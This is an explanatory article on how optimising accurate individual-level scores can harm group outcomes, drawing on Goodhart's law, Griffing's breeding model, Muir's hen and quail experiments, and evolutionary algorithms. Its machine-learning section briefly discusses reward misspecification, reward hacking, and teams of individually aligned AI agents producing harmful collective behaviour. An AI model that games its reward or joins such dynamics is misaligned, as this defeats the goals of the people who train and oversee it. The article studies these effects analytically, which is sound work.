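# Unintended group-level effects when individual-level proxies are optimised in machine learning

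## How a good measure of individuals can mislead about the group

A group-level side effect is an unwanted change in what a group achieves together that occurs when someone improves each member separately on a measure that is accurate for that member. It happens because the members affect one another. Animal breeders encountered this problem when they chose breeding stock by individual performance, and researchers now see it in machine learning.

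### Ten beds on one pipe

Suppose a grower has ten beds of tomatoes on a single water pipe. Each bed yields 50 kg in a season, 500 kg in all, and the grower weighs every crop without error. A wider valve draws more water to its bed, which adds 5 kg to that bed's crop and takes 1 kg from each of the other nine. The grower tries the valve on one bed, sees the crop rise to 55 kg, and then fits one to each of the other beds in turn. Every bed that gets a valve yields 5 kg more than it would have without one. With all ten valves in place, each bed has gained 5 kg from its own valve and lost 9 kg to the others, so it yields 46 kg and the garden yields 460 kg.

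The scales were accurate throughout. Comparing the beds would not have revealed the problem either. With five valves fitted, the beds with valves yield 51 kg and those without yield 45 kg, so a grower who ranks the beds by yield will fit valves to the other five.

In general terms, each bed is an *individual*, the unit that someone scores and changes. The weight of its crop is the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the grower wants, and the garden's total crop is the *group outcome*. The valve's *direct effect* is the 5 kg it adds to its own bed's score, and its *indirect effects* are the 9 kg it takes from the other beds' scores. The effect on the garden is the sum of the two, a loss of 4 kg per valve.

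The loss occurs only when individuals are scored separately, they affect one another, and the grower cares about the total. With a separate pipe for each bed, the same ten valves would have raised the crop to 550 kg. A grower who weighed the whole garden after fitting the first valve would have seen the crop fall to 496 kg and removed the valve. A grower who only wanted one prize-winning bed would have been right to buy one valve. The size of the group also matters. In a garden of four beds, each valve adds 5 kg to its own bed and reduces the neighbours' combined crop by 3 kg, so a sound trial on four beds would support using a valve that does harm on ten.

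The group outcome is the sum of the ten crops, so they cannot all end higher while the total falls. Each bed gains from its own change but loses more from the changes to the others. In a second form of the problem, the group outcome includes something that no individual's score contains. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that move shelves. Each robot's reward depends only on its own situation and actions, and the system's reward is the sum of these rewards. A robot working alone causes little or no harm, but when several carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once, people can no longer get through, even though every robot can still have a perfect task score. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use the term "negative side effects" for harm that comes from the robots' joint behaviour, which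 is close to the definition above, although the garden example shows that the harm can also appear in the scores themselves.

### Goodhart's law and what it leaves over

Most writing about measures that go wrong refers to Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy in 1975, wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, illustrate the law with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats for the money.

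Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favourable noise. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without changing their learning. In the adversarial variant, somebody with other aims exploits the proxy, as Hanoi's rat breeders did. The harm depends partly on the errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder selection stops helping if very large errors are common enough compared with the variation in the goal, and it lowers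 the expected value of the goal if they are more common still.

A measure can also be bad because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a machine that has limited resources and maximises a proxy covering only some of the attributes people value. They proved that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine could otherwise trade what remained of it for more of what the proxy measures.

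Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Total value is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if it started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, worth 4. Optimising an incomplete proxy can therefore do harm, but does not always do so. When it does, one remedy is to include beauty in the proxy.

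The grower wants only weight from each bed, and the ten weights add up to exactly the goal. But the grower made every decision using one bed's weight, which is a very incomplete measure of the garden, so the case could also be described in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, with the other nine beds as the missing attributes. The two problems are related, but in practice they need different remedies. Better scales or a longer list of things to measure about each bed would still leave the grower with 460 kg. The grower needs a score that includes a valve's effect on the neighbouring beds.

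Of the four variants, the causal one is closest to group-level side effects. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills. Building enough of them in one area changes the wind, so the earlier relation no longer holds. They stress that this can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding about the initial situation. A reader may reasonably file group-level side effects under the causal variant, though the fit is loose. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between proxy and goal, and for a single bed that relation never collapses. The weight still measures each bed's crop correctly, and the error arises only when the beds are added up.

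*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extended the scheme to systems with several optimisers. In one of its models, each agent raises its own variable, and the shared goal improves with the sum of the variables until the sum passes a threshold. The goal then drops suddenly and, as the sum keeps rising, falls as steeply as it had risen. Suppose the threshold is 100 and ten agents each have a value of 9. If one agent moves to 11, the sum rises from 90 to 92 and the goal improves slightly. If all ten make the same move, the sum is 110 and everyone is far worse off. This can happen even when the agents are collaborating, if they cannot see one another's variables. Manheim's example is fishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

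In the garden, each valve reduces the total crop by 4 kg, so installing one valve and weighing the total crop would reveal the problem. In Manheim's model, because of the threshold, the first few changes also benefit the group, so a trial with a few agents would correctly show a benefit but would not reveal the problem.

### Hens, Enron and a fair objection

The idea appears in writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) at least as early as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007). Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the blog GreyThumb between breeding hens and the fall of Enron, the American energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001. A breeder who keeps the hen that lays the most eggs may be keeping one that got ahead by pecking and harming the others. But a farm depends on the output of groups of hens, and in an experiment Yudkowsky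 cited, breeding from the best groups raised that output a great deal.

According to this account, Enron evaluated its employees every year, dismissed the bottom 10 per cent and gave the top performers huge raises and bonuses. GreyThumb's author argued that traders who sat side by side learned to game one another as well as the numbers, so the company was in effect selecting for aggressiveness and dishonesty. Yudkowsky drew a broader moral, mostly about evolution. He argued that people who set up a selection process should not expect the wonders of nature from it, because the results depend on exactly how they set it up, including whether they score each hen or the group. His post mentions evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that imitate breeding, but does not apply the hen argument to them.

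The Enron half is weak evidence. The GreyThumb passage is openly a guess about what traders "probably" did. Accounts differ even on how the ranking worked. According to Prospect's *Inefficient markets*, Enron graded its staff twice a year on a five-point scale, with 15 per cent in the lowest rank; according to a case study by the Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures at Auburn University, the bottom 20 per cent were forced out. No account here separates the effect of the ranking from Enron's other problems. The ranking's effect on incentives is easier to establish. While Enron was still reporting rising profits, Time noted the weakness of such systems: an employee who helps a colleague improves the colleague's rank at the expense of their own.

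A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that evolution had anything to do with what happened at Enron. Enron had rewarded traders for false profits that cost the traders nothing and the company a great deal. The commenter called this a badly designed incentive and added that not everyone who designs one thinks they have mastered evolution. Someone replied that the hen breeders could have kept egg production as their criterion and got many more eggs by applying it to groups instead of single birds.

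The objection that Enron is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law is partly right. A trader who books a false profit has a false score, which a perfect audit would correct. But a trader who refuses to help the next desk may have an accurate score, so an audit would find nothing wrong. Ranking makes matters worse because one person can move up only if another moves down, even when their work is unrelated. Because Enron mixes these problems, it is a poor example of the pure effect, in which accurate individual scores mislead about the group. The hens are a better example, though another commenter pointed out that breeders normally ignore such effects and still get higher yields year after year.

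### The same structure in machine learning

A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to lower the loss. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

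A *reward* is a number that rates how good an output or action is. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries different outputs or actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that receive high rewards.

The reward used in training is already a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the true objective, which developers cannot observe, from the reward that replaces it in training, which they build from people's judgements, another AI system's labels or programs that check the output. If the two rank outputs differently, the reward is misspecified, and any of the problems described in the previous pages on Goodhart can follow. But even if the reward were exactly right for every output taken alone, engineers would still be scoring outputs one at a time. They would be in the grower's position if the outputs affected one another or if people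 wanted something from the whole set.

Machine learning has several kinds of individual that get a score of their own:

- agents, meaning programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, often in an environment that they share with other agents;
- answers, where a model produces several for the same question;
- users, when a system chooses what to show each person;
- firms, each of which picks the model that makes the best decisions for that firm;
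- parts of a network, meaning groups of parameters inside one model, when a training method gives each part its own score.

An engineer who trains agents, or trains a model to produce answers, could in principle choose to score them as a group. Competing firms have no one in that position. Each firm measures its own results and has little reason to measure the others'.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual may match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, conclude from experiments with teams of AI agents that "alignment does not compose by default". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes a difficulty with such evidence: the studies it discusses use different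 notions of alignment, and none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. In the garden example, we assume the scales are right, but an experimenter with a badly behaved group of agents has to show that each agent's score was right for that agent alone. Otherwise the group may only be repeating a fault that every member had from the start.

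## Selecting the best individuals in beetles, hens and quail

Animal breeders can study this problem with unusually accurate scores, because counting a hen's eggs or weighing a quail leaves little room for error. They also decide which animals share a cage and which ones breed. In 1967 the geneticist B. Griffing developed a theory of how selection works when the animals in a group affect one another. Experiments on beetles, hens and quail have since tested parts of it.

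### Direct, indirect and total effects

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out Griffing's model for a group of n animals. Each animal's score is the sum of its own direct effect, the indirect effects of its n − 1 group mates, and chance:

score of animal i = D(i) + the sum of I(j) over its n − 1 group mates + chance

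D is the effect of an animal's genes on its own score. I is their effect on the score of each group mate, and it is negative if the animal does harm. Chance stands for everything the animals do not inherit.

An animal's own I does not appear in its own score. It appears in the scores of the n − 1 others. The animal's total effect on the group is therefore

T = D + (n − 1) × I

Breeders call this the total breeding value. For each valve in the ten-bed garden, T was 5 − 9 = −4 kg.

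For survival among hens that peck each other to death, D describes how well a hen avoids becoming a victim, and I describes how much she shortens the lives of the others. Researchers can estimate these effects without watching the hens. If the cage mates of one cockerel's daughters die early in cage after cage, the estimated I for that family will be harmful.

### When selecting the best lowers the average

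Keeping the highest scorers raises the average of the next generation only if high scorers also tend to have high total effects. Whether they do depends on variances and covariances. The variance of a quantity, V, measures how much it differs from animal to animal, and is never negative. The covariance of two quantities, Cov, is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. According to Ellen and colleagues, the response to individual selection has the same sign as

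r × V(T) + (1 − r) × [V(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, I)]

where

V(T) = V(D) + 2(n − 1) × Cov(D, I) + (n − 1)² × V(I)

and r is the relatedness of the group mates: 0 for unrelated animals, 0.25 for half-siblings, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for copies. Stricter selection makes the response larger and noisier scores make it smaller, but neither changes its sign.

Suppose that nine hens share a cage, that V(D) is 1 and V(I) is 0.09, and that Cov(D, I) is −0.15, so that good layers tend to harm their neighbours. A hen whose direct effect is one unit above average takes, on average, 0.15 units from each of her eight cage mates, or 1.2 units in all. Her total effect is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is also the value of the square bracket in the formula. If the cage mates are unrelated, r is 0 and only the bracket remains, so a breeder who keeps the best layers gets a flock that lays fewer eggs.

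Relatedness can reverse this result. In the same example, V(T) is 1 − 2.4 + 5.76 = 4.36, so the expression is 4.36r − 0.2(1 − r). It becomes positive once r exceeds about 0.044, and for half-siblings (r = 0.25) the expression equals 0.94. A hen with a tendency to peck now lives with relatives that partly share it, so they peck her too and her own score falls. V(I) is much smaller than V(D), but the formula multiplies it by 64 (8²) because each hen affects eight others.

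When a hen's cage mates are copies of her, r is 1 and only V(T) remains. Each cage mate has the same I as she does, so the harm she receives equals the harm she does, and her score is her total effect plus chance. Selecting on that score cannot lower the average, because a variance cannot be negative. Similarly, a grower who compared one bed from a garden full of valves with one from a garden without any would correctly reject the valve.

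Copies may still make no progress. Ellen and colleagues give the example of fights between two animals in which the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 0, so the average score never changes. In the model, D and I then cancel exactly and V(T) is zero.

The relatedness needed in real flocks can be much higher than 0.044. Ellen and colleagues used published estimates for laying hens to predict how one round of individual selection would change survival time. For crossbred hens, in which D and I were negatively related, they predicted a loss of 8.1 days with unrelated cage mates, no change with half-siblings and a gain of 8.1 days with full siblings. For purebred hens, in which the covariance was positive, they predicted a gain of 9.7 days even with unrelated cage mates. A breeder could not tell from individual hens' survival records alone which of these flocks was at risk.

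Group selection, which keeps every member of the best-scoring groups, avoids the reversal in this model. A group's average score includes each member's direct effect and its indirect effects on the others, so the score's covariance with T is never negative. For the crossbred hens, Ellen and colleagues predicted gains from group selection of 10.5 days with unrelated cage mates, 17.5 with half-siblings and 24.1 with full siblings. For unrelated purebred hens, they predicted a gain of 9.6 days, almost the same as from individual selection.

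### Flour beetles

Wade tested group selection in the 1970s with flour beetles, which sometimes eat one another. Wade formed groups at random and let either the largest or the smallest groups found the next generation. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Ellen and colleagues add that selecting individual beetles for larger populations made the next generation's populations smaller.

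This is strong evidence that group selection works, even in groups of unrelated animals. It is weaker evidence that an accurate individual score can mislead, because population size is a property of the group, and any individual measure in such an experiment can only be a proxy for it.

As a graduate student, William Muir, later a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, selected flour beetles for their ability to survive in a group on very little food. Muir recalled in ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that the beetles evolved to grow faster, so that they could pupate first and then eat the slower ones while those were still pupae. The selection measure correctly identified the beetles that survived, but they had done so partly by eating their neighbours.

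### Muir's hens

Muir's beetle results led to the hen experiment that Yudkowsky later cited. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to Ellen and colleagues. Muir did not trim the hens' beaks, although trimming is a common precaution to make their attacks less harmful.

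Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality in the group cages fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent. Eggs per hen housed, an average that includes hens that die, rose from 91 to 237. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the laying rate of living hens rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days. Survival roughly doubled and the laying rate rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

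Muir also kept an unselected control line, but in one-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent died in the sixth generation. This comparison suggests that sharing a cage caused most of the early deaths. It does not show how an unselected line in group cages would have fared over the same years, and survival depends heavily on conditions. In later work, Ellen and colleagues found that survival differed by 20 per cent between hens of the same generation at two locations.

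A companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), later added the missing control. It compared three stocks in one-bird and 12-bird cages: the group-selected line after seven generations, the unselected control line from which it came, and a commercial strain. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) gives mortality in the 12-bird cages at 58 weeks of age as 20 per cent for the group-selected hens, 54 per cent for the control hens and 89 per cent for the commercial hens. The difference between 54 and 20 per cent is smaller than the earlier fall from 68 to 8.8 per cent, but it is better evidence for group selection because both lines lived in the same kind of cage at the same time.

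In one-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the control hens. In 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most. The commercial hens' individual laying record was therefore accurate, but it was a poor guide to how well they would lay when caged together.

### The line that Muir probably never bred

The popular version of this experiment is more striking. According to the introduction to ProSocial World's interview, Muir bred from the most productive hen in each nine-hen cage. Within several generations, the hens became so aggressive that one cage held only three survivors, and egg production plummeted. The explanation given is that the best layer in each cage was the biggest bully. *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’?* (Aarssen, 2008) quotes nearly the same account from the 2007 book *Evolution for Everyone*.

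Muir's 1996 summary of the programme lists only the group-selected line and the unselected control. Craig and Muir add only the commercial strain. The 2014 review by Muir, Cheng and Croney identifies that strain as the Dekalb Delta, which a poultry company bred from the same stock as the other two lines and continued to select for productivity in single-bird cages. In the review's photographs of hens after a year in 12-bird cages, the birds presented as the product of "individual selection" are these commercial hens.

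None of these accounts mentions a line bred from the best hen in each group cage. Such a line would have been hard to produce. Muir explains in the same ProSocial World interview that breeders had moved hens to single cages because they could not tell which hen in a group cage had laid which egg.

One of Muir's own papers makes the record less clear. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that the hen studies "directly compared" individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. This agrees with the 2014 review if the individually selected line was the company's strain, which came from the same stock. That is the most likely reading on the available evidence, and it would mean that the line in the popular story never existed.

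A hen alone in a cage cannot raise her score by bullying others, so the company did not pick winners that had suppressed their neighbours. Its strain could still have come to do worse in groups. If genes that help a hen lay when alone also make her more aggressive, selecting for eggs in single cages will increase both laying and aggression. In Griffing's model, this gives the same expression in square brackets as selection among unrelated cage mates, provided that a hen's direct effect is the same alone as in a group. Genes for pecking could also have spread by chance in single cages, where they would not have lowered a family's score.

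Griffing (1968) showed in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* that if a breeder selects animals in groups of one size and uses them in groups of another, neither individual nor group selection can guarantee that the average will not fall.

The differences between the commercial and control hens are also hard to attribute to one cause, as is usual when comparing two lines, because the strains had been apart for years and the company may have changed many things besides egg number. Muir, Cheng and Croney say the two samples were 20 years apart, which is hard to reconcile with a selection experiment that began in 1982 and a comparison published in 1996. The hens are therefore good evidence that selecting whole cages helped, but weaker evidence that selecting the best individuals did the damage.

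### Quail in cages of sixteen

The quail experiments are closer to the popular story, because Muir did run an individually selected line in group cages. *Presentation of "Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs"* (Flutre, 2023) describes the design of the first experiment, which Muir published in 2005. Japanese quail are aggressive and sometimes cannibalistic, and Muir added competition for food. Sixteen birds shared a cage 61 cm square, with one feeder 15.2 cm wide that Muir's team filled once a day. Each day's food was enough for all sixteen if they wasted none, but in some cages the dominant birds kept others away from it.

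Muir spent two generations estimating direct effects (D) and indirect effects (I) on body weight at six weeks, then selected two lines for about six more generations. In one line, Muir chose birds by their estimated direct effects, as an ordinary breeding programme would. In the other, Muir chose them by their estimated total effect, D + 15 × I.

The birds selected on total effects became significantly heavier. After six generations, those selected on direct effects (their own growth) were slightly lighter, although the change was small enough to be chance. Mortality rose by 0.32 deaths per hatch (standard error 0.15) in the line selected on direct effects and fell by 0.06 (standard error 0.15) in the other, and the difference between these trends was statistically significant.

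In their 2013 experiment, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel selected two lines of birds in the same way but housed them differently. They estimated each bird's breeding value by the standard method, which combines its own record with those of its relatives and includes no indirect effects. They housed one line in family groups of half-siblings, and the other in groups where no two birds had the same father. Any bird that died before weighing was given a weight of zero. A bird that killed a cage mate therefore lowered the estimate for its own family in a family cage, but for another family in a mixed cage.

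The team measured progress in mini-generations, five of which make up one full generation. The table compares these results with those of the 2005 line that Muir selected on total effects, using figures from the 2013 paper.

| What the breeder estimated | Cage mates | Weight gain per mini-generation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | From different families | 0.13 g (0.40) |
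| Direct and indirect effects | From different families | 0.52 g (0.25) |
| Direct effects only | Half-siblings | 1.30 g (0.31) |

In the later part of the 2013 experiment, 6.6 per cent of birds died in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. Housing relatives together, with no change to the statistical model, improved growth more than estimating the indirect effects did. Muir and colleagues suggest this is because an index of total effects depends on reliable estimates of how much D and I vary and how they are related, which are hard to get. In a family cage, the score reflects the neighbours' pecking without a separate estimate.

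These results show that ignoring indirect effects can eliminate nearly all of a breeder's progress, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the average fall. Muir's original estimates for the quail were V(D) = 33.7, Cov(D, I) = −5.5 and V(I) = 2.87. With 16 birds in a cage, the bracket is 33.7 − 82.5 = −48.8, which predicts that individual selection among unrelated birds will lower the average. But cage mates also share conditions that they do not inherit, and a model that leaves this out exaggerates the genetic effects. In 2013 the team adjusted the estimates to V(D) = 24.6 and Cov(D, I) = −1.2, assuming the error was about as large as in an earlier analysis. The bracket is then 24.6 − 18 = 6.6, which predicts a tiny gain.

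The measured gain was 0.13 g, with a standard error three times as large, so the true response could have been a small gain, no change or a small loss. Ellen and colleagues call the response in the mixed cages negative at one point in their review, but give the positive figure elsewhere.

### Peaceful hens or meek ones

Aarssen, a plant ecologist, accepts that Muir's selected cages produced more eggs but doubts that the hens became cooperative. In Aarssen's account, a cage contains a few aggressive "strong-pluckers" and a larger number of passive "crumb-collectors". The strong-pluckers get most of the food and mainly fight one another. The crumb-collectors avoid fights, eat what is left and each lay a modest number of eggs. A cage with more crumb-collectors uses more of its food, so a breeder who picks the most productive cages picks those with the most crumb-collectors. Aarssen compares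 this with natural vegetation, where many small plants live among a few large ones and together produce most of the offspring.

Aarssen concludes that the experimenters were unknowingly selecting individual hens of one type. Some of the behavioural evidence fits this kind of explanation better than the idea that group selection made the birds gentler in general. In 12-bird cages, Craig and Muir saw fewer aggressive acts in the group-selected line than in the control line, and the most in the commercial strain. But when they set pairs of birds against each other, hens from the selected and control lines did not differ, and males from the selected line were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them.

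Other parts of Aarssen's account are harder to accept. Aarssen treats the line bred from each cage's best hen as a real result and explains why it failed. Aarssen also says that strong-pluckers kept attacking one another in the selected cages, but mortality there fell to about the level of hens living alone.

The disagreement has limited bearing on the choice of score. Aarssen grants that a crumb-collector lays few eggs, so a breeder ranking individual hens would discard her. She benefits the cage by leaving more for the other hens, and this benefit can be measured only with a score that includes them. Griffing's model has the same form whether a hen's good indirect effect comes from friendliness or meekness.

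### Why ordinary breeding usually works

A commenter on *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* objected that breeders succeed while ignoring indirect effects. The commenter also argued that the hen experiment was designed to bring out the effect, and that few farm animals or crops live packed together in tiny cages. Yudkowsky's post notes that milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again.

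The objection is largely right about how often selection goes backwards, and Griffing's formula explains why. The average falls only if good performers do enough harm to others to outweigh their own advantage. Ellen and colleagues collected estimates from many species and found no consistent relation between direct and indirect effects. The correlation was strongly negative for survival in crossbred hens (−0.83 to −0.37) and for trunk diameter in eucalyptus trees (about −0.9), close to zero in several studies of pigs, and strongly positive for bite marks in mink (0.90). A mink that bites more also receives more bites, so selecting for unmarked mink should make the whole group calmer. The signs differ even within poultry. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites one report that hens selected for egg production were more dominant and aggressive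 than unselected hens, and another that feed-efficient hens were less aggressive than inefficient ones.

Food scarcity can change the relation between direct and indirect effects within a single breed. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* (Piles, David and colleagues, 2017) analysed the growth of 6,264 rabbits raised in cages of eight, some with as much food as they wanted and others with 75 per cent of that amount. The correlation between direct and indirect effects on growth was about zero with full feeding and about −0.5 with restricted feeding. A rough calculation from these figures, with V(D) set to 1, puts the bracket in the formula at about 1 with full feeding and 0.2 with restricted feeding, which is much closer to a reversal but still positive. Selecting among fully fed rabbits may also give poor results on a farm that rations food, because an animal's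 total effect under one regime was a poor guide to its total effect under the other (a correlation of 0.26, with wide uncertainty).

Breeders also control indirect effects without putting them into a formula. Egg producers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. Ellen and colleagues point out that the standard test of a cockerel puts its daughters together in small family cages, so breeders who use it already score the birds on their total effects. Maize breeders similarly planted each family in its own row and judged the row as a whole. According to Muir, they did this because single plants vary too much, and they accidentally selected plants that grow well beside their relatives.

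Muir also told ProSocial World that an egg company that tested half-sisters in group cages became the largest in the United States, and credited much of its success to this method. Muir said the company that supplied the hens for the experiment kept using single cages and did not flourish. Muir was not a neutral judge, having urged breeders to select groups, and egg companies succeed or fail for many reasons.

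A record of successful selection does not prove that indirect effects are small. Ellen and colleagues note that nobody knows how much these effects matter in dairy cattle or in chickens raised for meat, because farms keep the animals in one large group, where the usual statistics cannot separate direct from indirect effects. Muir complained that pig breeders had found a small variance for indirect effects and dismissed it, forgetting that each pig affects all the others in its pen. His complaint is sound if the effect on each neighbour stays the same in larger groups, but Ellen and colleagues expect it to shrink for most traits because one animal can bother only so many others. A small estimate from a small pen may therefore not add up to a large total in a big one.

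Neighbouring plants of wheat and other cereals compete for light, water and nutrients, so these crops are a less safe exception than the commenter supposed. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* followed group-selected cereal plants over several generations and compared them with nearby conventional varieties and with their own first generation in the field. For comparison, the study had no randomly propagated or individually selected line from the same starting material, so it does not settle whether group selection caused the changes in yield. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

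### What group selection costs

Breeders do not use group selection everywhere because keeping entire families means that fewer families contribute to the next generation. Inbreeding rises, useful genes disappear by chance, and later progress slows. Muir and colleagues (2013) therefore doubt that pure group selection is sustainable, although it gives rapid gains at first. They recommend scoring each animal on its own performance plus a fraction of its cage mates' performance. For the quail, they calculate that giving each cage mate's score a weight of 0.2 and the bird's own score a weight of 1 achieves nearly the full benefit of group selection if the cage mates are at least half-siblings.

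With unrelated cage mates, group selection rarely does harm but is often slow. A good hen in a cage of nine unrelated hens has only a ninth of the influence on the cage's average, and if the breeder selects that cage, he also keeps eight other hens that may not be worth breeding from. He makes no use of differences between hens in the same cage. In Muir's computer simulations for the 2005 paper, which used 32 groups of 16 animals, selecting among randomly formed groups always raised the average, but did so inefficiently when indirect effects varied little.

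Traits that take a long time to measure are also hard to select for. Ellen and colleagues tried to breed hens that survive longer under commercial conditions, choosing birds by how long their sisters lived in family cages. After some generations of selection, the long-lived line survived 26 to 29 days longer than a line selected for shorter survival. Compared with an unselected control, its results were erratic: it survived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days shorter in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection was weak because the team had to choose parents before most survival records were available.

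Group-selected animals may also do badly among animals selected differently. Muir told ProSocial World that the pig company Newsham Hybrids used group selection with great success and its pigs' welfare improved rapidly. After a sale, the new owners got rid of the lines, calling the pigs "a bunch of pacifists" that took a beating whenever they met pigs from other lines. Farms commonly mix breeds, so the owners preferred aggressive pigs.

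## Which training methods let parts or candidates gain at each other's expense

Some of Muir's quail gained weight by keeping their cage mates away from the feeder. A computer program or a part of a neural network can gain at the others' expense only if the training method scores it individually and its behaviour affects how well the others do. Some training methods meet both conditions, but standard training of a single network does not.

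### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as programs or strategies. In each generation it gives every candidate a score, called fitness, then keeps the best candidates and replaces the rest with altered or recombined copies of the best.

Individual selection is usually harmless when each candidate is tested alone. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes a recent example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves AI coding agents. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests it on coding problems that people have chosen. A good agent may be copied more often than a weaker one, but it cannot make the weaker one do worse on the test.

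Candidates can gain at each other's expense when they play against one another or work as a team. Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, simulated 64 players in eight groups of eight. Each player played a 200-round game against every other member of its group. In each round, both players cooperated or defected according to rules based on the other player's last three moves.

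Under individual selection, the 32 players with the highest totals survived, and recombined copies of them filled the other 32 places. The program then randomly assigned all 64 players to new groups. Under group selection, the four groups with the highest totals survived intact, and the program made four new groups by recombining randomly chosen members of those groups. Each run lasted 1,000 generations.

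One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators scored 4 points each, and two defectors scored 2 each. If only one player defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 1. Defecting therefore adds 1 point to a player's score and subtracts 3 from the other's, whatever the other player does. In Griffing's terms, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −3, so each defection lowers the pair's total score by 2 points.

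Group selection produced a higher average score in this game and in two versions of the game chicken. It also produced the highest-scoring individual players, even though individual selection kept the top scorers. In one version of chicken, a pair's combined score is highest when one player defects and scores 10 while the other cooperates and scores 1. Individual selection removes the players who score 1, so the high scorers then meet each other and score nothing. Group selection keeps the low scorers together with the players who benefit from them.

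The rules that evolved under group selection were more forgiving of repeated defection than those that evolved under individual selection. After three defections in a row, 56 per cent of them cooperated, compared with 31 per cent under individual selection. After a single defection by a partner who had been cooperating, they were slightly less likely to cooperate (54 against 62 per cent).

Ladley and colleagues then tried 14,641 games, covering every combination of four payoffs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Individual selection gave the higher average in only one small region. In those games a pair does best by making opposite choices, which earn both players about the same. A group therefore needs roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Whichever type is rarer scores higher, so individual selection restores the balance. In the other games, group selection did better or there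 was no significant difference.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to individual selection, which reassigned players to new groups at random. Random regrouping keeps relatedness near zero, where individual selection is most likely to make performance worse. Group selection kept half of the groups intact, so some of its advantage may have come from keeping players together, as with the quail housed among relatives.

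Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, got a very different result. They simulated three predators, controlled by small neural networks, trying to catch two prey on a 100 by 100 grid. The grid's edges joined up, so the prey could not be trapped in corners. Each prey fled from the nearest predator. Successful teams usually had a blocker, which waited in the prey's path while the others drove the prey towards it.

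Rollins and Schrum gave predators fitness for catching prey and for finishing close to any that escaped. They scored this for each predator, for the whole team or both ways, and ran each version 30 times. With ordinary networks, team fitness did significantly worse than individual fitness, and using both did about as well as individual fitness alone. When each network had two output modules and could switch between them, all three versions caught nearly all the prey.

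Much of this result is due to the team's distance score, which was a group score but a poor proxy for catching prey. It averaged all three predators' distances from the prey, so a blocker waiting far away lowered the score whenever the prey escaped. Rollins and Schrum suspect that this made blocking harder to evolve.

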